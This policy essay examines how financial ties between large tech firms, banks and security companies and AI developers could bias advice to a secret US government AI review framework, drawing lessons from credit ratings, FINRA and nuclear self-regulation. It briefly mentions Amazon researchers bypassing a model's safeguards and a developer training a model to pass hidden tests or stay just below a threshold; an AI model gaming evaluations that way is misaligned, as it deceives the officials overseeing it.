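Several companies have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Seven technology companies then agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its public offering. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from an arm of TSMC. That list includes all four chip makers whose chiefs accepted invitations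 to the White House lunch on 29 September.

Nvidia also has a growing interest in open models. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia was buying the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

### Contracts, fees and loans

Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing with partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that in an April 2026 agreement, Amazon promised to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

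OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the three months to September 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's total. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* also describes OpenAI's $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business and its reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle.

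Cloud providers also earn a commission when they sell a developer's models. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic warned investors that relying on so few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". Anthropic was worried about its supply of computing power, but the same conflicts could affect what those partners tell officials.

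Some chip makers would lose money if a developer ran into trouble. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary by capefearadvisors based on company filings, describes $35 billion of debt behind Google chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. The commentary also reports that SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

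The banks' ties are smaller. About 22 banks were due to share roughly $550 million for arranging Anthropic's share sale, with more than $110 million each going to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks set for banner year* (2026). Banks accept low fee rates on such deals partly because they hope to win lending and trading business later. In October 2024, OpenAI got a $4 billion credit line from nine banks, including JPMorganChase, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. In April 2026, officials reportedly summoned five bank chiefs to hear about Claude Mythos Preview. Four of them ran banks that had agreed to lend to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

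### How these ties could bias advice

| Tie | Firms | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a developer | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other chip makers | Early release for that developer, delay for its rivals |
| Long contracts and commissions | Cloud providers, chip makers | Early release, because developers pay their suppliers out of sales |
| Models of their own | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Delay for rivals, and rules that only large firms can meet |
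| Fees and loans | Banks | Early release, especially before a share sale |
| Sales of protection | Cybersecurity companies | Delay for the public, early access for themselves, and expensive security requirements |

These interests vary enormously in size. If a delayed release lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on paper. Goldman's fee is about 0.2% of what the bank earns in a year, and a successful attack on its systems could easily cost it more than that fee. A bank's advice about a dangerous model is therefore probably less biased than a large shareholder's, although the bank knows less about the model.

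Many firms also have conflicting interests in AI developers. Microsoft profits when OpenAI sells more, but it launched seven models of its own in 2026 and wants customers to use those. If Anthropic releases a model early, Google gains as a shareholder but may lose as a competitor. An official who knows only that Google has a stake in Anthropic can't predict whether Google will be biased for or against Anthropic.

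Cybersecurity companies have an interest in making the threat sound serious, because frightened customers buy more protection. They may still be right, since the AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell, also found rapid growth in models' ability to attack networks. Officials should be more careful with advice that can't be checked against independent findings, such as a security company's opinion that the public should wait another six months for a model the company already has.

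Amazon's conduct in June is the best test so far of whether a stake in an AI developer keeps a firm quiet about problems with the developer's models. Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and their finding led to the export order. Fortune (2026) estimated that month that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $135 billion to $160 billion, and Amazon's cloud platform also lost the model. If Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House, as the Wall Street Journal reported, the company acted against its most obvious financial interest. But Amazon also builds competing models, and it would have shared the blame if criminals had misused Fable 5 on its platform. Officials would have needed to test the finding themselves whatever Amazon's motive was.

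Government officials can also have ties to the industry. CNBC reported that Cantor Fitzgerald, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run and his sons now run, helped arrange billions of dollars in financing for Nvidia's business partners. Business Today's *Bessent demands ‘dramatic shakeup’ at Nvidia* cites this report and also covers Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that several agencies had pushed for months to blacklist Megaspeed, a decision that belonged to Commerce. No evidence connects the delay to Cantor's business, and a White House official told Reuters that Trump has "complete confidence" in Lutnick. Still, Lutnick's department decides on Nvidia's export licences and imposed the controls on Anthropic.

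### Objections to an unpublished framework

Large developers had more influence on the rules than the rest of the industry. Gold (2026) reports in *White House to meet with top AI companies* that major AI companies worked closely with the White House on drafting both the executive order and the framework. Officials then explained the finished framework only to invited companies. According to Semafor, firms that weren't invited may not volunteer for a review because they don't know enough about it.

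In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups leading the effort, wants enforceable rules for advanced AI. In August it had complained that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", Nolan reported.

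Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises the opposite objection, calling the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he expects to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. This overstates what the order does, since no developer has to submit a model. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* also expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice, given the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The June export order makes it reasonable to worry that developers will feel compelled to take part.

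Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Senate Democrats wrote to the administration before the August meeting. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they asked which standards officials use, which agencies decide, what legal authority they have for export-control orders, and what recourse companies have. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, agrees that unpredictability makes the problem worse, but thinks cost matters more. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and companies can adapt them to their own needs, which publishing the framework would not change.

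Secrecy about the rules probably does little harm to most small laboratories today, because Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The harm would come when one of them caught up. OpenAI could plan its release date, secure storage and access logs around a review months in advance, while a newcomer would first have to find out whom to contact. A 30-day delay also hurts a company with one product more than it hurts Google, which has other products to sell in the meantime.

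The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, and the order classifies the benchmarking process without giving a reason. There are good reasons to classify parts of the process, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass or keep it just below the threshold. The questions might also reveal attack techniques the NSA uses or remaining weaknesses in American networks.

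The reasons for secrecy apply to the tests and perhaps to the exact threshold, but not to which office receives a model, the deadline for an answer or how officials choose trusted partners. The AI Security Institute published the number of steps in its simulated attack and the models' scores without giving attackers much help. OpenAI, which had seen a draft, publicly asked for "defined criteria, timelines" and a clear process, so the large developers may not all prefer secrecy.

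Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to take charge so that outsiders can question its decisions. This would make the process easier to scrutinise, but the agency would still depend on many of the same companies for information.

### Who gains from the exemption for open models?

The reported exemption of open-weight models helps American companies trying to catch up by letting them release such models without waiting for a review. It also suits Nvidia, which publishes open models, is buying the platform that distributes many of them, and sells chips to the companies that run them. Nvidia attended the August meetings, but no published evidence shows that it asked for the exemption or secured it.

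Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gain less from the exemption for open models than they appear to, because they would probably not have submitted their models to the NSA anyway. The best argument for the exemption is that a framework covering only American open models would delay them but not their Chinese competitors.

Some developers of open-weight models fear that the framework will hurt them. Customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A bank's purchasing department, for instance, might find it easier to justify buying a reviewed model than an unreviewed one. Nolan also found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. The framework would then favour the closed developers that supposedly carry its burden.

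The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds. Developers can't recall open models after release, so reviewing them beforehand is more valuable than reviewing closed ones. Officials could let developers of open models volunteer on the same terms as everyone else, which would also answer the complaint about approval.

### What happened when other industries judged themselves

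Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match, mainly for bonds with larger expected fees or lower quality.

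By the 2000s, rating agencies were using the same business model for complicated mortgage securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Even honest ratings would have turned out too high because house prices fell sharply, but Jiang and colleagues' results make it likely that fees also helped inflate the ratings.

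Commercial testers such as Irregular most closely resemble the rating agencies, since developers pay them to examine models. The comparison fits Amazon or a bank less well, because nobody pays them for a favourable opinion and they could suffer directly if a model they had called safe helped someone attack them. Moody's, by contrast, did not lose money on the bonds it rated. However, investors eventually found out which bonds had failed, whereas a victim may never learn which model an attacker used.

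The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American brokers and is funded mainly by fees and fines from the industry. Brokers can ask arbitrators to remove complaints from their public records. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had complaints removed this way were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the process had been removing useful warnings.

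The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, approving its rules and hearing appeals. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the Commission had reviewed the case. A committee of cloud providers with the power to exclude a developer would probably face a similar legal challenge, while companies that only give advice would not.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, many of them borrowed from other utilities, visit plants and grade them confidentially. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits INPO with major safety improvements. Utilities put pressure on one another because another accident anywhere could have ruined the industry. But INPO's repeated warnings failed to fix the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.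 The federal regulator shut it down in 1987 after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers have reason to fear that one disaster would bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete much harder than the nuclear operators did, so they can profit from a rival's delay. INPO could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant, and the voluntary framework has no equivalent. INPO's record supports keeping some findings confidential, because operators were more open with inspectors who didn't publish their grades.

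### Safeguards and their limits

Disclosing interests is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Companies that advise on a model could list their shares, contracts and loans involving its developer or its main rivals. Much of this is already public for Anthropic, but less is available for OpenAI, which hasn't sold shares to the public. Outsiders also can't match interests to advice while the government doesn't disclose the names of advisers and trusted partners.

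Disclosing a conflict of interest may not improve advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a closer look at the jars. Advisers who were paid more when the estimates were too high gave inflated figures, and inflated them further when they had to disclose how they were paid. The students did not discount the figures enough. Officials who can test a claim themselves are better protected than those students, which is another reason for the government to have its own testers.

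If every company with money in Anthropic or OpenAI had to recuse itself from decisions affecting them, officials would lose the help of the three largest cloud providers and most of the big chip makers. A narrower rule would be more practical. For example, Amazon could report a flaw in a model and explain how it found it, but have no say in when Anthropic or a rival may release a model. The federal criminal law on conflicts of interest covers the interests of an official's spouse and minor children but not those of adult children, so Lutnick's case, which involves his adult sons, depends on weaker rules about appearing impartial.

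The order partly separates advice from decisions, because the NSA director decides what counts as a covered model. This protects individual decisions from company influence better than it protects the rules, since a company that helped write the definition of a covered model may not need to influence how officials apply it. The government could reduce this problem by publishing proposed rules for comment, including from companies that missed the August meetings, and keeping only the tests classified.

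Independent evaluators working inside laboratories could give officials information from people who own no shares in AI developers. Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. By November, *AI #195*, a weekly review by the commentator Zvi, was describing OpenAI's evaluators as "somewhat embedded". The independence of such evaluators will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find. OpenAI limited the outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack to one week of events, and a developer could restrict embedded evaluators in the same way.

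Who chooses and pays the evaluator also makes a difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) took a random group of factories and instead assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Developers could pay into a similar fund for model evaluators and for the outside auditors they promised under the September accord. However, few organisations can test a frontier model, so evaluators would have to be drawn from a short list, and some would already have worked for several developers.

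An appeal would help a company that thinks a competitor's advice led to a wrong decision. The public doesn't know whether the framework includes one. Courts are too slow for a 30-day review, and a company can't easily challenge classified evidence. A senior official who took no part in the original decision could review it within a week, with help from cleared technical experts who have no ties to the companies involved. Developers and would-be trusted partners should both be able to appeal, because a developer can lose sales through a delay and a small security company can lose business by being left off a list.
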